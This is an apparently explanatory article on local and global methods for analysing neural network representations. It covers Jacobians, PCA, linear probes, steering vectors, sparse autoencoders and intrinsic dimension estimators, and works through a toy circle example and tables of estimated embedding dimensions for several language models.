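# Local and global analysis of neural network representations

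## What does it mean to analyse a representation locally or globally?

A neural network processes an input through a sequence of layers. Each layer outputs a vector of numbers, called activations, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks work, examine these vectors to learn what information about the input they contain and in what form. A global analysis gives one description that holds for all inputs of interest, such as a fixed set of directions, each with a meaning. A local analysis gives a description that holds only near one input, in one region or for one kind of data, and a different description may hold elsewhere.

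The part of the network up to a chosen layer is a function f that maps a point x in input space to its representation f(x), a point in activation space. In an image network, x is an array of pixels. In a language model, it is a sequence of token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words and word pieces of a text. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) points out that analyses that compare activations and analyses that use derivatives both start from this same function.

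Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, enough for different layers to pass information through different subspaces. It also has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the space, together with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful, so analysts look for directions and subspaces instead.

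The basic local object is the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of first derivatives of f at x. Its entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which activation i changes when input coordinate j changes. For a small change e to the input,

f(x + e) = f(x) + J(x)e + an error that shrinks faster than e.

A one-dimensional example shows how the error of a linear approximation grows with the step size. If f(x) = x², the derivative at x = 1 is 2, so the approximation gives f(1 + e) ≈ 1 + 2e. The true value is 1 + 2e + e², so the error is e². A step of 0.1 gives an error of 0.01, and a step of 1 gives an error of 1, which is as large as f(1). *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usable radius, the distance one can move before the error matters, shrinks where the function's curvature is large.

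The Jacobian of a simple network layer is the layer's weight matrix with each row multiplied by the slope of the corresponding unit's activation function. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) derives this form from the chain rule. The slopes depend on the input, so the Jacobian does too. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its total input is negative and passes the total on unchanged when it is positive, so every slope is 0 or 1. The Jacobian therefore keeps the weight matrix's rows for the active units, and the other rows are zero.

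### The common global tools

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes activations collected over many inputs, subtracts their mean, and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix. Keeping the first k of them approximates every activation as the mean plus a weighted sum of the same k directions. Elhage and colleagues ran PCA on the token embeddings of transformers and found that in wide models the embeddings were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, class PCA as global and contrast it with t-SNE and UMAP, two plotting methods that preserve the relations among neighbouring points.

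A linear probe tests whether a linear function of the activations can recover some property of the input. Given activations h with known labels y, the analyst fits a weight vector a and an offset b that minimise the sum of (a·h + b − y)². The same direction a is then used for every input. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes Inference-Time Intervention, a method that trains one probe for each attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) to separate true answers from false ones, and keeps the heads whose probes predict best. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether later layers use it.

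Steering vectors are directions that an experimenter adds to the activations to change a model's behaviour. The usual recipe takes a set P of prompts that express a concept and a set N of prompts that do not, and subtracts one mean from the other:

v = mean of f(x) over P − mean of f(x) over N.

While the model runs, the experimenter replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The method is global because it uses the same v for every prompt. One variant, Activation Addition, computes v as the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, while contrastive activation addition averages such differences over many pairs. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which uses about 50 pairs per behaviour, criticises the loose use of "difference of means" for all of these variants, including those that involve no averaging. *AutoLexSteer* (2026)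 points out that P and N often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the concept, and that v may then carry those differences too.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a much larger stock of directions than PCA but only a few of them at a time. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long code z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),

where σ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

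ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is one direction in activation space, and the matching entry of z gives the amount of it. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z),

where S penalises non-zero entries and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. A common S is the sum of the entries' absolute values. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, instead control the number of non-zero entries, and use a σ that outputs zero until an entry passes a learned threshold. Their dictionaries range from about 16,000 directions to about a million, with targets of between 20 and roughly 650 active directions per activation. Other designs keep only the k largest entries, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does, and need no penalty. An SAE counts as global because the dictionary W_dec is the same for all inputs, although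 the handful of active columns differs from one input to the next.

### Three senses of "local"

Researchers use "local" in at least three senses, often without distinguishing them. Allen and colleagues, for instance, group interpretations of a single observation with interpretations of a subset of the domain.

The sentence "The patient reported a sharp pain in her left knee" can illustrate all three. Suppose an analyst takes the residual stream at the word "in", halfway through a language model's layers.

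In the narrowest sense, "local" refers to an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of one input. The analyst keeps the sentence and asks how tiny changes to its embeddings would move the representation. The Jacobian gives the size and direction of that movement. It might show that a nudge to the embedding of "sharp" moves the vector at "in" further than an equal nudge to the embedding of "patient". In an early example reported in *Representation Learning* (2012), Rifai and colleagues found that the leading directions of the Jacobian corresponded to small shifts and rotations in autoencoders trained on images of digits, and to exchanges of words within a theme in autoencoders trained on documents. Because a text vocabulary is finite, replacing "sharp" with "dull" moves the embedding a fixed distance, and a small enough neighbourhood contains no other real sentence.

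"Local" can also refer to a region of activation space. The analyst then asks which other activations lie near this one, whatever texts they came from, and how they differ from one another. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides activation space into such regions with a mixture of factor analysers, a model that gives each region its own centre and its own few directions of variation. Some regions contain activations for a single word, such as "in", from varying contexts, and others contain activations related to a broad theme, such as films or emotions. The "in" of the example might therefore share a region with the "in" of a cookery book or a train timetable.

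In the loosest sense, a local analysis covers a restricted set of inputs, chosen by subject or source. The analyst groups the example sentence with other clinical text and fits a description to that text alone. O'Neill and colleagues trained their SAEs only on about 195,000 medical questions, some 50 million tokens. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, suggest similar restrictions for biomedical data, such as to one stage of a disease or one organ. A person defines the set, and no distance is involved.

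Inputs that are close in one of these senses can be far apart in another. The clinical "in" and the timetable "in" may be neighbours in activation space, but their sentences are about different subjects, and no small change to the embeddings turns one sentence into the other. "In" and "knee" come from the same clinical sentence but may fall in different regions of activation space. Shafran and colleagues found that regions tended to group inputs by word in Gemma-2-2B, and more often by theme in Llama-3.1-8B.

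Inputs that are close together don't necessarily have similar representations either. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) shows two nearby images that have no meaningful visual difference but produce dramatically different outputs from a network. The paper attributes this partly to the dimension of the input, since a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels and many small effects add up. Because the output is a function of the last hidden representation, that representation must also differ between the two images, at least along the directions to which the output layer is sensitive.

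Evidence for one kind of locality therefore does not automatically support another. For example, a better SAE for medical text is weak evidence about how far a Jacobian stays accurate around one medical sentence, because the activations for even a narrow subject are spread over many regions.

### Local coding and local explanations of outputs

The phrase "local representation" also has an older meaning, unrelated to neighbourhoods. In a local code, one neuron stands for one concept. In a distributed code, each concept is a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Eight on-off neurons can mark eight concepts in a local code, but they have 256 possible patterns in a distributed code. Whether a code is local or distributed is a property of the network's representation, while the researcher chooses whether to analyse it locally or globally, and either analysis can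 be applied to either code. For example, a researcher can do local analysis by taking the Jacobian of a distributed representation, as in practically every modern case. An SAE is a global method meant to convert a distributed representation into something close to a local code, with one entry of z for each concept. In the residual stream, the distinction between local and distributed codes also depends on the coordinates, since a rotation would spread a one-neuron concept over many neurons without changing the network's behaviour.

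Local explanations of an output are closer to local analysis of a representation. They identify which features of a particular input drove the network's prediction. Samek and colleagues describe a standard version for a network that produces a single score. Near a reference input where the score is zero, they approximate the score as a sum with one term per feature. Each term is the derivative of the score with respect to that feature, multiplied by the feature's difference from its reference value. In one example, a small network predicted that a concrete mix would be weak, and the terms attributed this to low cement content and below-average age, partly offset by a high quantity of blast furnace slag. LIME, another well-known method, samples inputs around the one being explained and fits a linear model to the network's outputs there.

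The gradient in such methods is a Jacobian with a single row, so these methods share some mathematics and a limitation with the local analysis of representations. Montavon and colleagues point out that sensitivity analysis, which scores each feature by its squared derivative, explains how the output varies rather than its value. With a car detector, it can be used to answer "what makes this image more/less a car?" but not what makes it a car in the first place. Likewise, the Jacobian of a hidden layer describes how the representation changes around x but does not explain why the representation at x is f(x).

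### Explanations valid on a ball

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give a formal definition of a local explanation, building on the ideas behind LIME. Let f be the network's function and let T be a candidate from some class of transparent models, such as short lists of rules. Two measures are needed: L(T, f, A), the error of T as a stand-in for f on a region A of input space, and Ω(T), the complexity of T. The candidate approximates f on A if

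L(T, f, A) ≤ (the lowest error that any model in the class can approach on A) + ε

for a chosen tolerance ε. It is an explanation of f on A if, in addition, Ω(T) ≤ κ for a chosen limit κ. For a global explanation, A is the whole set of inputs relevant to the task. For a local explanation at x₀, A is the ball

B_r(x₀) = all x with d(x, x₀) ≤ r,

where d is a distance on input space.

Local and global are thus the ends of a scale set by r. The first-order approximation is the case where T is an affine function (a linear map plus a constant) and r is very small. The definition also covers the other two senses of "local" if A need not be a ball. For a region R of activation space, A is the set of all inputs x with f(x) in R, which may lie in scattered pieces of input space. For medical text, A is given by a list. One weakness of the definition is that its error condition is relative to the class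 of candidates. If every transparent model does badly on A, the least bad one still meets the condition, even though Fossemò and colleagues describe a local explanation as one with low error. Conversely, the limit κ can rule out every model that is accurate enough.

Fossemò and colleagues wrote the definition for a network's output, in their case a preference between two recipes. Several things change when f(x) is a hidden representation. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) explains the main one using the example of a cancer risk model, whose two outputs are the probabilities of death with and without treatment. A user can ask about either output, or about their difference, which is the effect of treatment. The components of a hidden representation have no such labels, so there is no principled way to choose which one to explain.

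Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid the choice by turning the vector into a single number. For a given input x, they define g(x′) = f(x)·f(x′), the inner product of the representations of x and any other input x′, and apply an ordinary attribution method to g. If the method's scores normally add up to the output minus a constant baseline, the new scores add up to ‖f(x)‖² minus a baseline. Rotating activation space doesn't change the inner product, which suits the residual stream. But reducing the vector to one number loses information. The gradient of g at x is J(x)ᵀf(x), so a gradient method gives a score of zero to any input change that moves the representation at right angles to f(x), however large the movement.

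An analyst must also choose how the error measure L compares vectors. Euclidean distance weights all directions of activation space equally, but later layers may respond strongly to some and hardly at all to others. A linear explanation also becomes harder to read. For a single score on a 50,176-pixel image, it has one coefficient per pixel, and a person can view it as a heatmap. For a representation with 1,000 dimensions, it has about 50 million coefficients, too many for a person to interpret directly. Researchers who analyse representations locally therefore summarise the linear map. They count the independent directions in which the representation responds, look for the input changes to which it responds most, or use the pullback metric, which measures the distance between neighbouring inputs by how far apart their representations are.

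## Why might one global description miss what a local one finds?

The case for local analysis rests on three claims. First, a smooth curved set is nearly flat at a small enough scale, so a few directions can describe a small piece of it even if the whole set extends through many. Second, the direction that corresponds to a concept may change from one context to another. Third, a single global dictionary must use the same directions everywhere, even if activations vary differently in different regions. A curve with one degree of freedom can illustrate all three claims and the drawbacks of working locally.

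### A circle in twenty dimensions

Suppose that a network's inputs differ only in an angle t, such as the time of year, and that all angles are equally likely. One layer represents the angle as

f(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, ..., cos mt, sin mt) / √m.

As t goes once round the circle, f(t) traces a closed curve in 2m dimensions, or 20 dimensions when m = 10. Every point on the curve is at distance 1 from the origin.

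PCA does not simplify this curve. Each coordinate has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/(2m), and no two coordinates are correlated, so all 2m principal components are equally important. With m = 10, one component accounts for 5% of the variance, and an analyst needs 19 of them to reach 95%. Yet one number, t, determines every point. Close to any given t, the curve runs along its tangent,

f′(t) = (−sin t, cos t, −2 sin 2t, 2 cos 2t, ..., −m sin mt, m cos mt) / √m,

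and this one direction accounts for over 99% of the variance among points within 0.025 radians.

That radius comes from limiting the error of the linear approximation. For m = 10, the tangent vector has length about 6.2 at every t, and the second derivative has length about 50.3. A step of e radians therefore gives a linear displacement of about 6.2e, with an error of at most about 25e². This bound is under 10% of the displacement when e is below about 0.025. An interval of that radius covers less than 1% of the circle, so it contains about 8 of 1,000 uniform samples.

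In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. They studied how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires counting the characters in the current line. They averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components held 95% of the variance, although only the count varied. A linear probe predicted the count well (R² = 0.985), but the averages lay on a twisting curve, not a straight line. They attribute the curvature to the need to tell counts apart, because 150 clearly separated positions on a line would require vectors of very different lengths, while a curve can separate neighbouring counts at similar lengths.

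PCA, the global description, found the right subspace, since changing the activations only within those six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. But the six components don't show that the averages lie only along a curve inside that subspace.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of where such curves come from. They prove that if how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them, then the principal components of the months' word embeddings are sines and cosines at whole-number frequencies, as in f. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries, which produce other shapes, such as a sphere for the positions of stars and planets.

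In Karkada and colleagues' formula, however, the amplitude falls as the frequency n rises, roughly as 1/n when words remain correlated over long intervals. The toy curve has equal amplitudes, so it exaggerates the difficulty for PCA. With amplitudes of 1/n and m = 10, the first two components hold about 65% of the variance. The local approximation improves much less. Its usable radius grows only from 0.025 to 0.032 radians, because the high frequencies contribute little variance but much of the curvature. Neighbouring months are 0.52 radians apart, so neither radius reaches from March to April.

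### Directions that turn

The tangent at t is the direction in which the angle increases, and it turns quickly as t changes. With m = 10, the tangents at two points 0.1 radians apart have a cosine similarity of 0.69. At 0.2 radians they are almost at right angles, and at 0.3 radians, or about 17 days of the year, the similarity is −0.61. If an experimenter measured the direction of "later in the year" at one date and added it to the activations for a date 17 days later, it would push the representation towards earlier dates.

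Averaging doesn't help, because the curve is closed and returns to its starting point:

average of f′(t) over the circle = (f(2π) − f(0)) / 2π = 0.

No single direction corresponds to "later" (increasing t) everywhere. But the first two coordinates of f are proportional to cos t and sin t, so a global description can still recover the exact angle t from these two fixed directions with a nonlinear formula.

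In a language model, the surrounding text may have a similar effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3, a Google model, yes/no questions with known answers. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the answer to find a direction that separates factual answers from non-factual ones. Some of the training prompts told the model to give the opposite of the true answer, so that the direction would track facts and not just the expected reply. They then replayed scripted conversations, including one about whether the model was conscious and one in which it came to describe itself as a god. Answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they had been along the direction, but factual answers to questions about the conversation's topic moved to the non-factual side.

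A probe that works in one context can therefore give reversed answers in another. This is weaker evidence for dividing activation space into neighbourhoods, because the contexts differed in the conversation that came before and the experiment did not group activations by distance. The probe may also have tracked something narrower than factuality. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations may depend on a role cued by the conversation. If so, the answer that suits the role might be what changed between contexts.

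### One dictionary for every region

An SAE has a single dictionary, but it behaves partly like a local method. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) point out in *SplInterp* that an SAE is an affine function of the activation as long as the set of active entries stays the same. The activations that share an active set form a convex region with flat sides, so the SAE is piecewise affine. An SAE that keeps the 3 largest of 80 entries has up to 82,160 such regions, but it describes all of them with the same 80 decoder directions.

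Budd and colleagues compare this with the most general piecewise-affine autoencoder, which can use unrelated directions and offsets in each region. For a region R_i and a limit of K_i directions, they prove that the best reconstruction of an activation x is

x̂ = x̄_i + the sum over l = 1, ..., K_i of (ξ_l · (x − x̄_i)) ξ_l,

where x̄_i is the mean activation in the region and ξ_1, ξ_2, ... are the leading eigenvectors of the region's covariance matrix. In other words, the best method is a separate PCA in each region. The proof first shows that, for any choice of directions, the best offset makes the average error in the region zero. The remaining error is then the variance that the K_i directions leave out, and the leading eigenvectors leave out the least. If each active coefficient carries a penalty λ, a direction is worth keeping only when its eigenvalue exceeds λ, so the number of directions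 adapts to how many the local data need. The best regions minimise the total error plus penalty, which makes finding them a clustering problem similar to k-means.

The best combination of clustering and local PCA reconstructs the data at least as well as an SAE with the same regions and the same number of active directions, because such an SAE is one of the autoencoders the theorem optimises over.

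When the circle is divided into 32 equal arcs, local PCA with one direction per arc leaves about 0.5% of the variance unexplained. An SAE with 32 entries, one active at a time and an offset of zero, leaves about 11%. The SAE does worse because all its outputs for a given arc lie on a line through the origin, at right angles to the arc. Its one coefficient can place the output near the arc but can't describe movement along it. With two active entries, the SAE can blend neighbouring directions, and the error can fall to about 1%. It then uses one more coefficient per input than local PCA, but it stores only 32 decoder vectors, whereas local PCA stores 64 vectors, a centre and a direction for each arc.

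The theorem places no limit on the number of stored vectors. If the general autoencoder used all 82,160 regions of the 80-entry SAE, with a centre and three directions for each, it would need 328,640 vectors. Its advantage in accuracy therefore doesn't mean it uses a fixed number of parameters better. Budd and colleagues also ran a small test on 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters. An 80-entry SAE had a lower error than k-means but a higher error than k-means with one local direction per cluster. The result agrees with the theory but adds little to it, because this kind of SAE, with three active entries, could in principle copy every point in a plane exactly, so any error it made came from training.

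Local PCA is also harder to interpret, because a code in one region has no relation to a code in another. On the circle, a coefficient of 0.05 means a short step along the tangent of one arc, but a step in a different direction in another arc. Even the sign is arbitrary, because an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector. On a curve, an analyst could orient every tangent towards increasing t, but regions with several directions have no such natural order. In the mixture of factor analysers, rotating a region's directions among themselves does not change the model, so Shafran and colleagues treat the subspace those directions span as the meaningful object. In an SAE, by contrast, entry 17 adds the same direction wherever it is active, so an analyst can hope to label it once.

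That hope fails when the entries themselves are local. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a curved set. It can use a fixed group of directions that span the whole set (20 for the toy circle), or it can tile the set with directions that are each active on one stretch. They trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found an inefficient mixture of the two, which needed many more directions to reconstruct a curved set than the number of dimensions the set spans. For calendar years, some entries were active once every ten years, in step with the final digit, while others carried information about the decade.

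Such an SAE preserves the curve but spreads it over many entries without indicating which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues could not recover the groups from the angles between decoder directions. Statistics on which entries are active together worked better, although the researchers call grouping after training a workaround. According to the Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, SAEs with different encoders divide activation space differently, so changing the encoder can reveal some concepts and hide others. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues propose an alternative model. They prove that its best solutions recover certain kinds of data spread over several curved sets, and they report better results than SAEs of equal capacity.

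### Nearly empty neighbourhoods

Local analysis requires enough samples near the point of interest, and in high dimensions there may be almost none. *Curse of dimensionality* (Bourel, 2019) explains that if data fill a cube of edge 1 uniformly in p dimensions, a smaller cube containing a fraction r of the data must have an edge of r^(1/p). To hold 1% of the data, the smaller cube needs an edge of 0.63 in 10 dimensions and 0.955 in 100. In 100 dimensions, the neighbourhood therefore covers nearly the whole range of every coordinate. A cube with an edge of 0.5 holds about one sample in a thousand in 10 dimensions, and fewer than one in 10³⁰ in 100.

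Collecting more data brings neighbours closer only slowly. *Introduction to Local Methods for Regression and Classification* gives the median distance from the centre of the data to the nearest point when the sample grows tenfold with each added dimension. This distance rises from 0.067 for 10 points in one dimension to 0.091 for 10,000 points in four, so even exponential growth in the sample does not keep neighbours equally close.

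In high dimensions, the nearest points also stand out less from the rest. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) define distance concentration as the tendency of all pairwise distances in high-dimensional data to become almost equal. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, prove that under broad conditions the distance to the nearest point approaches the distance to the farthest as the dimension grows, and they observed the effect with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. If the data have p independent coordinates, the squared distance between two points is a sum of p independent terms, so its mean grows in proportion to p but its standard deviation only in proportion to √p. For Gaussian data in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 2% of the mean, so ranking points by distance mostly ranks chance differences.

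### Bias against variance

Even where neighbours exist, a local fit uses only some of the samples, which creates a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is error from a description that is too simple for the data, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Variance is error from fitting to a limited and noisy sample. The expected squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance. *Overview of Supervised Learning* contrasts the linear model, which is stable but biased, with averaging over nearest neighbours, which is apparently less biased but less stable.

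A global model can avoid the exponential growth in data that high dimensions otherwise require, if its assumptions are right. *The curse of dimensionality* gives the average squared error of a correct linear model as σ²p/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise, p is the number of coefficients and n is the number of samples. With 20 coefficients and 1,000 samples, the error is 0.02σ². A local straight-line fit to 8 samples has an error of 0.25σ². It has only two coefficients, a slope and an offset, but it uses less than 1% of the data.

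The circle can show both kinds of error at once. Suppose that an analyst has 1,000 evenly spaced samples, knows the angle of each, and estimates the tangent at one point by fitting a straight line to the samples around it. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 affects each of the 20 coordinates, which is less than a quarter of the coordinate's own spread. The typical errors, as percentages of the tangent's length, are:

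| Radius in radians | Samples used | Error from curvature (bias) | Error from noise (variance) | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 8 | 0.4% | 89% | 89% |
| 0.11 | 35 | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 95 | 49% | 2% | 49% |

The radius that kept the linear approximation accurate gives a nearly useless estimate because noise swamps the small movements within it. A radius more than four times as large is about the best available. It works partly because the second-order errors on the two sides of the point cancel when the analyst estimates a slope. Ten times as many samples would reduce the best radius by only a little over a quarter. The same noise can make estimated directions vary from place to place even when the true direction is constant.

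### When few intrinsic dimensions are enough

The calculation with the cube assumes that the data fill all the available dimensions, but samples from the circle do not. They have 20 coordinates, yet the share within 0.025 radians of a given point would be the same 0.8% with two coordinates or two thousand. The number of neighbours within a small radius depends on the intrinsic dimension d, the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and shrinks as the d-th power of the radius. *Example*, a set of teaching notes, explains in this way why nearest-neighbour methods succeed on images of handwritten digits, which have many pixels but probably lie close to a set of much lower dimension.

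Distances can remain informative for the same reason. Copying the circle's 20 coordinates 200 times would give the data 4,000 dimensions, but every distance would grow by the same factor, so the nearest points would stand out as clearly as before. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, prove a converse to Beyer and colleagues' result and apply it to linear latent variable models, in which hidden variables generate the observed coordinates. These shared causes make the coordinates depend on one another, so the argument from a sum of independent terms no longer applies.

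A radius as small as 0.025 works only if the intrinsic dimension is very low. If two independent angles must each lie within 0.025 radians of their targets, about 60 of a million uniform samples qualify, and with three angles only about one in two million does. Researchers have estimated the intrinsic dimension of language model representations, and the amount of data a local method needs depends on that dimension.

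Strong curvature can make a local method fail even in one dimension. With m = 100 instead of 10, the circle still has one degree of freedom, but the usable radius falls to about 0.0026 radians, and a neighbourhood of that radius contains less than one of 1,000 samples on average. A tightly folded curve may also pass close to itself, so neighbours in activation space can have very different values of t.

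Noise can also extend beyond the few dimensions of the data, and the error in the estimated tangent depends on the total length of the noise vector. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 affected 4,096 coordinates instead of 20, the vector's length would be about 3.2, more than three times the curve's distance from the origin. At a radius of 0.025 radians, the error would then be about 13 times as long as the tangent.

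## Are language model representations low-dimensional near a given input?

A few directions can describe a neighbourhood of activation space only if the activations there have low intrinsic dimension, meaning that they vary in few independent ways. Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points, and have done so for both static token embeddings and contextual activations. Static token embeddings are the rows of a model's embedding matrix, one fixed vector for each entry in the vocabulary. Contextual activations are the vectors at later layers, which depend on the surrounding text. The two can have quite different geometry, though researchers often cite results on one as evidence about the other.

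### The two-nearest-neighbour estimator

In data of intrinsic dimension d, the number of neighbours within a small radius r grows as r^d. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact in an estimator, TwoNN, which needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its first and second nearest neighbours.

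Let μ = r₂/r₁, and suppose that the density is constant out to r₂. The ball of radius r₂ then has exactly one other point inside it, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The chance that this point lies within r₂/m of the centre is the ratio of two volumes:

P(μ > m) = (r₂/m)^d / r₂^d = m^(−d), for m ≥ 1.

The ratio therefore follows a power law. Neither the density nor r₂ appears in it, so crowded and sparse regions give the same distribution. Taking logarithms gives P(log μ > s) = e^(−ds), an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, and the estimate is

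d ≈ 1 / (mean of log μ over all points).

In high dimensions, a point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. A mean of 0.1 gives d = 10, with the second neighbour typically about 10% further away than the first. In two dimensions, the mean is 0.5 and the second neighbour is typically about 65% further away.

Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the distribution of log μ instead of taking the mean, and discard the largest 10% of ratios because a few outliers can distort the fit. With 2,500 points, they estimated a dimension of 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a sheet rolled up in three dimensions.

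The older Levina–Bickel estimator uses k neighbours of each point:

d ≈ (k − 1) / (sum over j = 1, ..., k − 1 of log(r_k/r_j)).

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) gives the variance of the estimate at a single point as about d²/(k − 3). With k = 20, the standard deviation is about a quarter of d, so researchers usually pool estimates from many points.

### Sources of bias

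Using more neighbours reduces the variance of the estimate, but it also exposes the estimate to curvature and changes in density. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) compares estimates for 2,500 points from each of two six-dimensional sets, a sphere and the set of rotations of four-dimensional space. As the number of neighbours, k, rose to 50, the Levina–Bickel estimate settled below six for the sphere and above six for the rotations. An analyst who doesn't know the shape of the data therefore can't tell whether to correct the estimate up or down.

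Sampling density sets the scale at which dimension is measured. Neighbours are closer together in a denser sample, and a curved set is flatter over shorter distances. In the tests in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), the bias and variance of every estimator shrank towards zero as samples grew. With noisy data, however, closer neighbours can make the estimate worse. Facco and colleagues sampled a flat plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. About 1,000 points gave the correct dimension of 2, but larger samples gave higher estimates because neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter. They recommend repeating the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range over which it stays constant. In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) instead change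 the scale by using ratios of distances to more distant neighbours, which also makes the estimate more robust to noise.

The noisy circle from the previous section would fail this kind of test. Its 1,000 samples are about 0.04 apart along the curve, but the noise separates two samples by about 0.3. Nearest neighbours would therefore mostly reflect the noise, and TwoNN would estimate a dimension well above 1.

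Estimates also tend to be too low when the true dimension is high. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, generated datasets with 5, 15, 40 and 80 dimensions inside a 768-dimensional space and estimated their dimensions as 5, 14, 28 and 45.

Duplicates and near-duplicates cause errors in both directions. Two identical vectors have r₁ = 0, so the ratio r₂/r₁ is unusable. Two nearly identical vectors have a tiny r₁ and an ordinary r₂, which gives a large ratio and lowers the estimate. If a point's two nearest neighbours both belong to a tight, distant cluster, the ratio is close to 1, which raises the estimate. Exact duplicates are common in left-to-right language models, because texts with the same opening words have the same activations at those words. *Less is More* (2025), a study of contextual activations, removes duplicates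 before searching for neighbours.

### Static token embeddings

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, studied the GPT2, Llama3 and Gemma2 families. They estimated each token's local dimension with PCA rather than distance ratios, counting the components needed to explain 95% of the variance among its 1,200 nearest neighbours. In GPT2-medium, whose embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, the tokens they list had counts from 508 to 635. Tokens with lower counts had more coherent neighbours. The neighbours of "56" (508) were other numbers, while those of "oit" (635) were unrelated fragments.

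Lee and colleagues conclude that the embeddings lie on a lower-dimensional manifold, but compared with their baselines, the counts are weak evidence that the dimension is low in absolute terms. Points from a Gaussian cloud, which has no such structure, had a count of 611, and even the lowest count for a token was only 17% below that. PCA on 1,200 neighbours, over 2% of GPT2's vocabulary, also counts every direction into which a curved set bends, which is why it needed 19 components for the toy circle. Lee and colleagues put more weight on the relative values. For a sample of 500 tokens, these mostly agreed between models of different sizes in the GPT2 and Llama3 families, but not in Gemma2.

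Estimates based on distances between neighbouring points are much lower. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) reports such estimates for Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. The estimated dimension rose with model size, but remained so far below the width that 90% to 98% of the dimensions were redundant. Quemy reproduced these figures, including a rise from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion, but argued that most of the rise was an artefact.

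Quemy attributes this to a "hub" of embedding-table rows that are unusually short and so lie near the origin. Suppose the other rows have length ρ and are roughly at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras, two of them are about 1.41ρ apart, but each is only about ρ from every row in the hub. The two nearest neighbours of a row outside the hub are therefore both in the hub, at almost the same distance. If the second is 1% further away than the first, log μ is about 0.01, about what a 100-dimensional set would give.

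Quemy tested this explanation by removing the shortest tenth of the rows and, separately, by scaling all rows to the same length. The Levina–Bickel estimates with five neighbours include:

| Model | Width | All rows | Shortest tenth removed | Rows scaled to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| Pythia-12B | 5,120 | 122 | 17 | 17 |
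| Gemma-4 | 5,376 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| K3 | 7,168 | 63 | 20 | 17 |
| GLM-4.7 | 5,120 | 71 | 18 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 5,120 | 754 | 74 | 34 |

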